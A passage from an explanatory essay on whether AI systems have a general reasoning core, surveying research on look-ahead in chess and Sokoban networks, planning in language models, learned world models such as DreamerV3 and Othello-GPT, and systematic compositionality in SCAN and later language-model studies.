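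The important square was often the one where the player's following move would land. In the tenth layer, replacing its activations reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other 61 squares, excluding the one where the first move lands and the one altered in the input, had an average effect of only 0.55. A probe predicted that future move with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported that the network processes information about several lines of play and about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this look-ahead behavior varies greatly between positions.

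This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but little evidence of how often it does, since Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require it. Their results also fit the objection about duplicated machinery, because the network seems to have learned each piece's moves many times over. They found 22 attention heads (components that move information between squares) that follow the pattern of a knight's moves, 27 that follow a bishop's and 29 that follow a rook's, spread fairly evenly through the layers.

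Sandmann and colleagues found that the network also learned heuristics in training that can override its look-ahead. They read off its top-ranked move after each layer and identified 8,648 puzzles where the correct move ranked first partway through but not in the final output. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was still working. Most of the correct moves began a line that sacrificed a piece, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to weaken the network's bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

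Bush and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. It learned by reinforcement learning, without an explicit model of the game, and it applies the same layers three times before each move. Using very small probes on each square's activations, the researchers could predict whether the player would later step there and from which direction, and whether a box would leave the square and which way it would go. Together these predictions formed connected routes, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The routes improved when the researchers made the network wait for a few turns before acting.

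To find out whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They changed the activations to represent the squares on the short route as ones the player would never step on, and the first square of the long route as directing the player along it. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time. Changes of the same size in random directions succeeded 27.8% of the time. For routes where the player pushes a box, the success rates were 80.6% and 4.1%.

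Training can produce search, as Wentworth expects, and it did so most clearly in a network that reuses its layers. It is less certain that this search is retargetable. The intervention changed the Sokoban network's route but not its goal of putting boxes on targets, and the chess network's goal was always to win. Both networks also represent their plans in terms of the squares of one particular board. Bush and colleagues found similar planning in a version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

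### Rhymes and planning ahead in language models

Language models deal with a much wider range of subjects, so a general planning mechanism would matter more in them. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. The model normally ended that line with "like a starving rabbit." *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead when the researchers suppressed internal features associated with "rabbit." The model had represented the rhyming word in advance and used it while writing the words that led up to it.

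Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same ability in openly available Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They distinguish forward planning, in which a representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word, from backward planning, in which the representation also causes the model to choose suitable words leading up to it. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to write "an" before "accountant." The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest models always wrote "a." Switching off features for the planned word made the correct "an" less likely.

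In rhyming couplets, however, Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning. When they changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words in between were no better suited to it. Claude is much larger, which may explain the difference.

They conclude that these models have "piecemeal planning abilities" instead of a single planning mechanism. Choosing an article and writing a couplet use different circuits, and a model learns each circuit when the circuit reduces training error enough to justify the parameters it uses. This is evidence against the compactness premise, at least for models of this size. But it concerns only planning within the network over a few words, and a language model can also plan by writing out its reasoning.

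### Mystery Blocksworld

PlanBench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether language models can solve planning problems described to them. Many of its problems come from Blocksworld, where a hand moves blocks one at a time to build given stacks. The internet has a lot of text about picking up and stacking things, so a model might do well from familiarity alone. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the structure of each problem and changes the words. "Pick up" might become "attack," and a block on top of another might "crave" it. The new wording doesn't affect a classical planner, which uses only the structure of the problem.

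*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the accuracy of early language models trained to follow instructions fell to nearly zero on the renamed problems, and that researchers widely concluded that language models could not plan. In the paper's tests on 300 four-block problems, GPT-4.1 solved 92% with the usual names and 18% with the new ones. QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning, solved 96% and 35%.

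QwQ-32B's score ranged from 5% to 47% across 15 sets of new names, and it did worst when the names suggested some other coherent activity, such as gardening. When the names were random strings, the model recognized the puzzle as Blocksworld and solved it with much less reasoning. Debnath and colleagues renamed the terms a few at a time and found that an older model's score (Qwen 2.5-72B) fell from 67.5% to 40% on the same 40 problems.

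More recent models do far better. Corrêa and colleagues created 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. They compared language models, which had one attempt and no tools, with classical planners, which had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. A separate program checked every plan the language models produced. The researchers also used a version of the problems in which they replaced every name with a random string.

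| System | Solved with usual names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the best language model roughly matched the best planners, even without meaningful names. The model needed far more computing power than the planners, which run on one processor core and often finish in seconds.

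Random strings may be an easier test than misleading words, given what happened with QwQ-32B. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. But recognition doesn't explain its success, because in the four domains it never recognized, it solved 134 problems with random names and 141 with the usual names. It also solved seven fewer with random names in the domains it recognized.

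Some language models therefore seem able now to plan from a problem's structure in domains they do not recognize. Kharlapenko and colleagues found part of a mechanism for this in QwQ-32B. As the model reasoned, its internal representation of "attack", one of several names used for picking up a block, became more like its representations of the other names. They averaged these representations across the sets of names and inserted the result early in new attempts, which raised accuracy by up to about ten percentage points for some names and by less on average. QwQ-32B's base model, the version before its reasoning training, showed much the same convergence when it read the same text. Apparently, pretraining had already enabled the model to form representations that don't depend on names, and the reasoning training made it write enough for this to help.

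None of this shows that the models use general-purpose search. Corrêa and colleagues found both general techniques and domain-specific strategies in Gemini's reasoning. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This strategy works for any number of blocks and involves hardly any search, but it doesn't help with Sokoban, where Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 15 of the 45 problems with the usual names.

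## World models: a skill of building them or a store of knowledge

Unless somebody supplies a description of its actions, a planner has to learn a world model. In standard notation, a world model is an estimate of

P(s′ | s, a)

which is the probability that the next state will be s′ if the current state is s and the agent takes action a. Suppose a robot tries to grasp a cup on a table. Its world model might give a probability of 0.7 that the cup ends up in the gripper, 0.25 that it stays where it is and 0.05 that it falls over. By feeding each predicted state back into the model with another action, the robot can follow a plan to its end without moving. Researchers also use the term for video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, but planning depends on this narrower sense.

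A finished world model is full of domain-specific content, such as how slippery cups are. The procedure that builds it might not be. It has roughly five steps:

1. Choose variables to describe the situation, such as the position of the cup.
2. Predict what will happen next.
3. Compare the prediction with what does happen.
4. Revise the model to reduce the error.
5. Explore where the predictions are most uncertain.

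None of these steps is specific to cups, so the building procedure is a better candidate for a general reasoning core than stored knowledge is. In principle, such a procedure can be completely general. Solomonoff's predictor, an idealized learner, considers every program that could have produced its observations, but no computer can run this predictor. The practical problem is to find a procedure that works in many domains and still learns in a reasonable time.

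### DreamerV3

The program DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) present in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, is one of the best examples of a general building procedure. It contains three neural networks: a world model, an "actor" that chooses actions, and a "critic" that estimates how much reward will follow. Training works like this:

1. Encode: the world model turns each observation, such as an image from a game, into a short code. It also learns to reconstruct the observation from the code, which forces the code to keep most of the information.
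2. Predict: using a running memory of past codes and actions, the world model predicts the next code, the reward, and whether the game will continue. Researchers call this prediction in latent space, because the model predicts its own codes and doesn't have to draw the next image first.
3. Imagine: starting from moments in its real experience, the actor chooses actions and the world model predicts the results. This produces imagined trajectories 16 steps long.
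4. Improve: the critic learns to estimate the total reward from each imagined state, including reward beyond the sixteenth step. The actor learns to favor actions that turn out better than the critic expected.
5. Act: the actor plays in the real environment and gathers new experience, which the world model learns from in turn.

Unlike MuZero, DreamerV3 doesn't search ahead when it acts. The world model still encodes each observation for the actor, but it generates imagined trajectories only during training.

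Hafner and colleagues ran this procedure with the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots, three-dimensional mazes and Minecraft. It outperformed methods that specialists had designed and tuned for particular domains. Much of what made this possible is rather mundane. Rewards might be around 1 in one game and 1,000 in another, and such differences used to force researchers to adjust the settings by hand. DreamerV3 passes large numbers through the function

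symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1 into 0.69 and 1,000 into 6.91, so the same settings can handle both.

The procedure is a compact program and is almost domain-independent (it uses one type of encoder for images and another for lists of numbers). Keyon Vafa, a computer scientist at Harvard, says in an article that Scientific American (2025) republished that the paper is about "training a single algorithm to perform well" across diverse tasks. But that algorithm has to build a new world model for each task. Hafner and colleagues used networks with 12 million to 400 million parameters in their scaling tests, and they mention a single world model covering many domains only as a direction for future work.

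Building each model also takes a lot of experience. In Minecraft, every DreamerV3 agent learned to find diamonds within 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed. Expert players find a diamond in 20 to 30 minutes, though they have played before. DreamerV3 may need so much experience partly because of the way it explores. It keeps some randomness in its actions and doesn't deliberately look for situations where its predictions are poor. Its successor, Dreamer 4, avoids the problem by learning from recordings, in which someone else has already done the exploring. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds without any practice in the game itself.

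In another of the 2023 experiments, Hafner and colleagues stopped different training signals from shaping the codes. Performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations and much less on learning to predict reward. So most of what the model learned about a world in that experiment probably wasn't tied to one goal, and might be reusable for a new one.

### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

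Some capable agents learn only which action to take in each situation, without being given an explicit world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if such an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices contain a world model.

The theorem makes several assumptions about the environment. It has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher," or a choice between several sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but it must satisfy a regret bound, meaning a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n,

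chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Richens and colleagues recover the transition probabilities by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose the robot's chance of grasping the cup is 0.7, but an observer doesn't know this. The observer offers the robot a choice between two goals, succeeding at most r times in ten attempts or succeeding more than r times. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) sets out a version of the proof in which each option requires a different first action, so the first action reveals the agent's choice. The observer then repeats the offer with different values of r.

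| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r successes | Perfect agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

The agent switches between 6 and 7, which happens only if the chance of a successful grasp is between about 0.65 and 0.74. The observer has therefore learned that chance to within a few percentage points without watching any grasps. With 100 attempts, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

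An imperfect agent may switch at slightly the wrong place. If P is the true probability, the theorem guarantees that the error in the estimate is no more than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.07. It is smaller for agents that can handle longer sequences. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need to contain such a model.

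The agents in the theorem are general in that they can achieve many goals in one environment. The recovered model covers only that environment, so a robot that meets the theorem's conditions in one kitchen might be helpless in another. Richens and colleagues say that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge, including which of two things causes the other when both change together. They also point out that the theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with the model.

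The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that the agent is competent. An agent that makes nearly the best choice between "at most 6" and "more than 6" successes must have something equivalent to an estimate of the odds, so the conclusion is less surprising than the title suggests. It still seems fairly robust. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate probabilities on average even from agents that failed completely at some goals. Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly see.

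If the theorem applies at all to real agents, an agent that is competent in many environments needs accurate knowledge of each of them. This is an argument for a large store of knowledge, though a small procedure might have built that store.

### Othello boards, taxi routes and orbits

A network trained only to predict sequences might also build a world model, because knowing the state of the world makes the next item easier to predict. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Emergent World Representations* by training a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from random games of Othello. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Probes could read the contents of each square from the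 network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board.

This result convinced many people that prediction alone can produce a world model. Richens and colleagues prefer to reserve the term for models that predict how states change, and would call Othello-GPT's internal board a representation of the state. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, a 2024 essay on LessWrong, argues that the network calculates the board by combining many local rules, such as "if the last move was on this square and those neighboring squares are occupied, these discs have changed color." A programmer would write one rule for trapping discs and apply it to every square and direction. The network seems to have learned that rule many times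 over, much as the chess network in Jenner and colleagues' study learned the knight's move in 22 separate components.

An accurate representation built this way may fail in unusual situations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looked for such failures in transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns, but they often treated two routes to the same intersection differently, even though both should leave a driver with the same options. A street map reconstructed from one model's directions included streets that don't exist, some of which ran over the top of others. When the model trained on shortest routes was forced off its chosen route at about 1% of turns, the share of valid journeys fell from nearly all to about two-thirds.

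These failures are compatible with the theorem, because a model that gets lost after a detour doesn't satisfy the regret bound for goals that include detours. They also show how much a world model depends on exploration. Vafa, Chen and colleagues applied similar tests to Othello and found that a network trained on random games had a much more coherent model than one trained on championship games. Good players avoid most possible positions, so their games contain little information about what would happen in them.

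A follow-up concerned the choice of variables. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted their future positions very accurately. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to find the formula that best matched its answers. According to Newton's law, the force between two bodies is

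F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The program found a different, meaningless formula for each sample of solar systems. The transformer had learned to continue orbits without learning anything it could readily reuse to calculate forces.

This doesn't show that prediction can never lead to a law. A planet follows nearly the same ellipse on each orbit, so a model can predict its position from the shape of the orbit alone. Johannes Kepler did so decades before Newton published the law of gravitation, and the network's training didn't require more than that. Newton's variables proved valuable because they also apply to falling apples, tides and comets. A procedure that revises a model only until its predictions are accurate in one domain will often end up with variables that are useless in the next.

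### Qwen-AgentWorld

To find out whether the skill of world modeling transfers, researchers have to train a system on one kind of environment and test it on another. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) did this with language models that imitate computer environments. The model reads a description of a system, the earlier actions and responses, and a new action, then predicts the system's response. For example, if the action is a command to count the bytes in a file, the model has to work out the number.

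The full project covered seven kinds of environment. In one experiment, the team used reinforcement learning to train a language model with no previous training in this task on terminal environments alone, in which a user types commands to an operating system. They then tested it on three other kinds of environment. GPT-5.2 graded each prediction against the real response for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and the team converted the grades to a 0–100 scale.

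| Environment | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal (used in training) | 32.8 | 47.0 | 14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 11.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| Calls to software tools | 53.5 | 58.5 | 5.0 |

The Qwen Team conclude that the model learned something general about how environments respond to actions, how errors spread and how changes of state build up. They may be right, but the environments share a lot of content. The software engineering tasks include commands typed into the same kind of terminal and, like the tool calls, often return the contents of files. The best evidence for the team's conclusion is web search, which has much less in common with a terminal but gained slightly more than software engineering and more than twice as much as the tool calls.

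Scores in all three held-out environments rose within the first ten training steps, which is very little time to learn how environments work. The model may instead have mostly learned to imitate a computer's output, by keeping to the expected format and leaving out explanations that no real system would print. This would transfer, but it is a much smaller achievement than a general skill of world modeling. The experiment compares the model only with its own starting point, so it can't show how much the same model would have gained from reinforcement learning on, say, mathematics.

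World models clearly still need stored knowledge. On the full benchmark, the best score any model achieved for web search was 37.8, compared with 68.5 for software engineering. Predicting search results takes detailed knowledge of what is on the web, which skill at prediction cannot replace.

Another of the team's experiments removes some of the content shared between training and testing. They trained an agent to search for information in fictional worlds, using a simulated search engine that returned invented facts. On a real-web benchmark, the accuracy of the individual items it collected rose from 34.0 to 50.3, compared with 45.6 for the same model trained with a live search engine. Invented facts don't help answer real questions, so the agent must have learned to search better. But searching is a skill of acting rather than of building world models, and the simulated search engine worked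 much like a real one.

The team also found that training on prediction made the same model a better agent, even on types of task that the training didn't include. Its score on a benchmark of calls to software functions rose from 62.3 to 71.3. In another task, the model had to repair a mail server that was rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the training, it assumed that the server chose a delivery route before checking whether the recipient existed, so it kept changing the routing settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the check came first, and fixed the list of recipients. The habit of predicting a result before acting could help in any domain, but here it also required knowledge of the order in which one particular program does things.

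### Learning an unfamiliar environment

A more direct test is to put people and AI systems in an environment that none of them has seen before. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, each with its own objects and rules. The player first explores a world for as long as it likes, with no score or goal, and can reset it to try something again. It then has to do one of three things:

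- fill in the hidden parts of a scene
- report when the rules of the world change
- plan a sequence of actions that produces a particular arrangement

This makes 129 tasks in all. Having three types of task matters because a player could do well at one with a narrow trick, whereas a good model of the world would help with all three.

The 517 human participants did substantially better than five leading AI models. Warrier and colleagues attribute the difference to how the participants explored and updated their beliefs. Both are steps in building a model, so this suggests the AI models were weak at the part of world modeling that could most plausibly belong to a core. However, people saw the worlds in a graphical interface while the AI models used a text-based one, which may account for some of the gap. The AI models are also from 2025, and the ARC Prize Foundation has since reported large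 gains on ARC-AGI-3, a comparable test that uses unfamiliar games.

Epoch AI, a research organization, tests learning over a longer period with the card game Earthborne Rangers. A model normally plays the game ten times and can take notes, and Epoch scores only the last two playthroughs. But because the game is on sale, a model may have read about it during pretraining, so a high score could reflect either stored knowledge or learning during the test.

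### Core knowledge

People may do well in new environments partly because they never start from nothing. In *Core Knowledge* (2007), the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler argue that humans are born with a few separate systems for representing important parts of the world:

- Objects: they hold together, move along continuous paths, and affect each other only on contact. Infants look longer at events that seem to break these rules.
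- Agents: they have goals and pursue them efficiently.
- Number: infants can tell roughly how many things they are looking at. At six months they can distinguish 8 dots from 16, but not 8 from 12.
- Space: toddlers who have lost their bearings in a room use its shape to work out where they are, and tend to ignore the color of the walls.

Spelke and Kinzler also suggest a possible fifth system, for recognizing members of one's own social group.

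Infants have had months of experience by the time psychologists test them, so they could have learned some of this. Spelke and Kinzler answer partly with studies of newly hatched chicks, which can recognize a partly hidden object although they have seen almost nothing.

If this view is correct, evolution has already done part of the first step of model building. A baby doesn't have to discover that the world divides into objects, whereas DreamerV3 has to find its own variables in every new game. The built-in structure must be expressible as a short program, because it has to fit in the genome. But it is not fully domain-independent, since expecting things to be solid and continuous helps in kitchens, warehouses and most video games, but not in contract law or quantum mechanics.

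It may also have helped the people who took AutumnBench, since its worlds consist of objects that move and interact. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much such expectations matter. They changed a simple game so that ladders, enemies and other objects no longer looked or behaved as people would expect, while the underlying problem stayed the same. The time people took to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than twenty. The players were adults, so the experiment can't separate what they were born with from what they had learned. But it suggests that much of the human advantage in a new environment comes from knowledge people bring with them.

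## Systematic compositionality: recombining known parts

People can also handle new situations by recombining familiar parts, an ability researchers call systematic compositionality. Someone who understands "jump," "walk" and "walk twice" will understand "jump twice" on first hearing it. This depends on abstraction, because the rule "to do X twice, do X and then do X again" keeps what "walk twice" and "run twice" share and leaves a gap for the verb.

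Suppose a language of commands has 20 verbs, 10 modifiers such as "twice" and "backwards," and two connectives, "and" and "after." Each verb can stand alone or take one modifier, which gives 20 × 11 = 220 simple commands. Joining any two of these with a connective gives 220 × 2 × 220 = 96,800 more, for a total of 97,020. Someone could memorize all of them, or learn the 32 words and the rules for combining them. With the rules, learning one more verb adds 9,933 commands.

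The number of composite tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps. If there are H basic tasks, there are H^T ways to chain T of them together, so ten basic tasks make a million chains of six. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) concludes that a general system can't learn every composite task separately, so it must learn the basic skills and how to combine them. If the method for combining them is short and works in every subject, it is a good candidate for part of a general reasoning core.

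### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that neural networks cannot explain this ability. Their target was connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple connected units instead of a system that manipulates symbols. The argument has five steps:

1. Language abilities are systematic. Nobody who speaks English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John." A tourist who has memorized a phrase book might know only one of them, but native speakers are never like that.
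2. Thought is systematic too. Understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
3. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that each part means roughly the same thing in both.
4. Connectionist networks don't have to represent thoughts this way. A unit that stands for one of these thoughts has no parts in common with a unit that stands for the other, so a network could easily have one without the other.
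5. Connectionism therefore fails to explain how thought is organized. At most, it describes the hardware on which a system of structured symbols runs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same reasoning to inference. A network could infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store" and from a sentence listing four people, but not from one listing three. They claim that no real mind has gaps like this. They also expect that animals are systematic, so that any animal able to learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger.

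Connectionists usually reply that a network can learn to behave systematically without anyone building the ability in. A trained network can spread a thought across many units, and training might lead it to use the same pattern for "John" wherever he appears. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can behave systematically, but they object that the architecture would just as readily permit a mind full of gaps, so it doesn't explain why people have none. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) describes this challenge as a dilemma. If connectionists can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by having a network implement a language of thought, they haven't offered an alternative to one.

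Connectionists proposed many models in response, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge. Others have questioned whether people are as systematic as the argument assumes, and the evidence is mixed. The paper *Systematicity* reports strong experimental support for the kind of generalization that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe, and finds that two widely used types of network fell short of it.

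McLaughlin's dilemma matters for theories of the human mind but much less for AI, because a network that had learned to implement a language of thought would still have the ability to recombine known parts. For AI, it matters more whether training reliably produces that ability and how far it extends.

### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested this with a small artificial language called SCAN. A network reads a command such as "jump left" and has to produce the matching actions, here a left turn followed by a jump. SCAN's 13 words form 102 commands that don't use "and" or "after". Joining any two of these with either word brings the total to 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910.

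Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and keep a running memory of it. They then tested the networks on commands missing from the training data, using several methods to choose which commands to leave out.

| Commands left out of training | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| All those that need 24 or more actions | 20.8% |
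| All those that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All those that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

In the first result, one network scored about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands. But nearly every piece of a randomly chosen command appears in the training data, so a network can do well by joining familiar pieces.

In both of the last two results, the key phrase appeared in training only on its own. The results differ because many other commands involve turning left. "Walk left," for example, means turning left and then walking, so the left-turn action appeared in many contexts during training. The jump action appeared only with the single word "jump." The network's internal representations of "run" and "look" were similar, but its representation of "jump" was not close to that of any other verb.

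The errors in the "turn left" test were also odd. For example, one network correctly interpreted "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left," a kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said no mind has.

The "jump" test may be a little unfair, because nothing in the training data indicates that "jump" is like "walk", whereas people already know that both are verbs. Lake and Baroni considered this objection and added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. With eight of these commands, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network could learn how "jump" combines, but it needed many examples, whereas a person would need none. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up study, confirmed the main conclusions. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) adds that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones,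 though their errors suggested that they hadn't fully learned any of the rules.

### Training on changing grammars

Six years later, the same researchers trained a network to be systematic. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used a standard transformer with only about 1.4 million parameters. They changed the network's training tasks without adding any machinery for handling symbols.

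The training consisted of 100,000 episodes. In each one, a program invented a new grammar, which gave meanings to a handful of made-up words, and used it to produce examples. The network read up to 14 examples and then had to interpret new phrases from the same grammar. In the grammar that Lake and Baroni kept back for testing, the examples showed meanings like these:

| Phrase | Meaning | What it shows |
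|---|---|---|
| dax | red | A name for a color |
| dax fep | red red red | "Fep" repeats the color before it three times |
| wif blicket dax | green red green | "Blicket" alternates the colors on either side of it |
| dax kiki lug | blue red | "Kiki" swaps the order of what is on either side of it |

One of the new phrases was "wif blicket dax kiki lug." The examples show that "kiki" applies last, so the left side is green red green and the right side is blue. Swapping them gives blue green red green.

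A word might name a color in one episode and a way of combining colors in the next, so the network couldn't rely on word meanings stored in its parameters. It had to work them out from the examples in each episode, which is in-context learning. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

Lake and Baroni gave the same test to 25 people, who answered correctly 80.7% of the time. The network was right 82.4% of the time when it sampled answers according to the probabilities it gave them. On phrases whose meanings were longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The most systematic of ten trained networks got everything right when it gave only its top-ranked answers.

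The network's scores closely match human scores partly because Lake and Baroni deliberately trained it on some answers containing typical human mistakes, at about the rate that people make them. One common mistake is to treat every word as the name of a color, which accounted for 24.4% of people's errors and 56.3% of the network's. The perfect score is therefore better evidence than the close match that a network can learn to be systematic.

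The method also solved the "jump" test. In this version, the meanings of SCAN's own words changed from one episode to the next. The error rate was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer with ordinary training.

But the new method had an error rate of 100% on SCAN commands that need longer sequences of actions. It also failed on three types of unfamiliar sentence structure in COGS, which tests translation of English sentences into logic. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes. In these two benchmarks, the network learned to put new words into familiar structures but not to build new structures.

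These results support the connectionist reply, since an ordinary network became systematic through training alone. But a person had to write the program that generated the grammars, and the network's skill covered only the kind of grammar that program could produce. The network has few parameters, but nothing suggests that it could combine steps in a proof.

### Longer chains in large language models

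Large language models learn from text full of recombined parts, but they used to struggle with long chains of steps. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that language models became less accurate as multi-step problems grew. That finding is no longer a reliable guide to what the best models can do. In the planning tests described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the problems even when random strings replaced every name. A plan works only if each step fits the situation that earlier steps produced, so the model must have combined many actions with unfamiliar names.

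It is less clear how models acquire this ability. *OMEGA* (2025) examined reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Models that practiced two skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but they almost always failed to generalize to problems that needed both.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that such models had never had a reason to practice combining. They invented a task in which a model predicts what a function does to a string of letters. For example, one function removes adjacent repeated letters, and another removes vowels. Applying them in that order turns "tihess" into "tihes" and then "ths." The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16," so a model couldn't guess from the names what they did.

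The researchers first taught 25 functions, one at a time, to an open model with 8 billion parameters. They then split the functions into two groups. In the second stage, the model practiced with functions from one group, and the test used combinations of functions from the other.

| Second stage of training | Chains of two functions | Chains of three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
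| Imitating its own correct answers on chains of two | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on chains of two | 64% | 27% |

Only the last kind of training worked well, and it also raised accuracy on chains of four from 1% to about 15%. Before this training, most of the model's errors on chains of three came from ignoring the combination, for instance by applying only one of the functions. Afterwards it never did this, and most of its errors came from applying an individual function incorrectly.

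Yuan and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem to test whether training had taught them to combine functions or only made them use an existing ability more often. On chains of five functions, a model trained on single functions and chains of two was 4 percentage points ahead of one without that training when each had a single attempt, and about 25 points ahead when each had around a thousand. The gap should have narrowed with more attempts if the training had only made existing good answers more common.

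They then tested the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, a player could answer 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown but hadn't practiced combining functions solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on strings alone, including chains of two functions, it solved 35%. It solved only about 6% of puzzles with four numbers, though the other models solved almost none.

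The Countdown results are stronger evidence of a general skill than the string results, because Countdown players have to find a combination of parts themselves, as someone writing a proof does. In SCAN and the string task, the problem specifies which parts to use and in what order.

### Results from 2026

Later studies confirm some of these findings and qualify others. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems with checkable answers so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs did better on sets of three than models trained on the original problems. Accuracy was 69% instead of 40% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and 78% instead of 58% for one with 30 billion. Consistent with *OMEGA*'s results, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also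 improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them.

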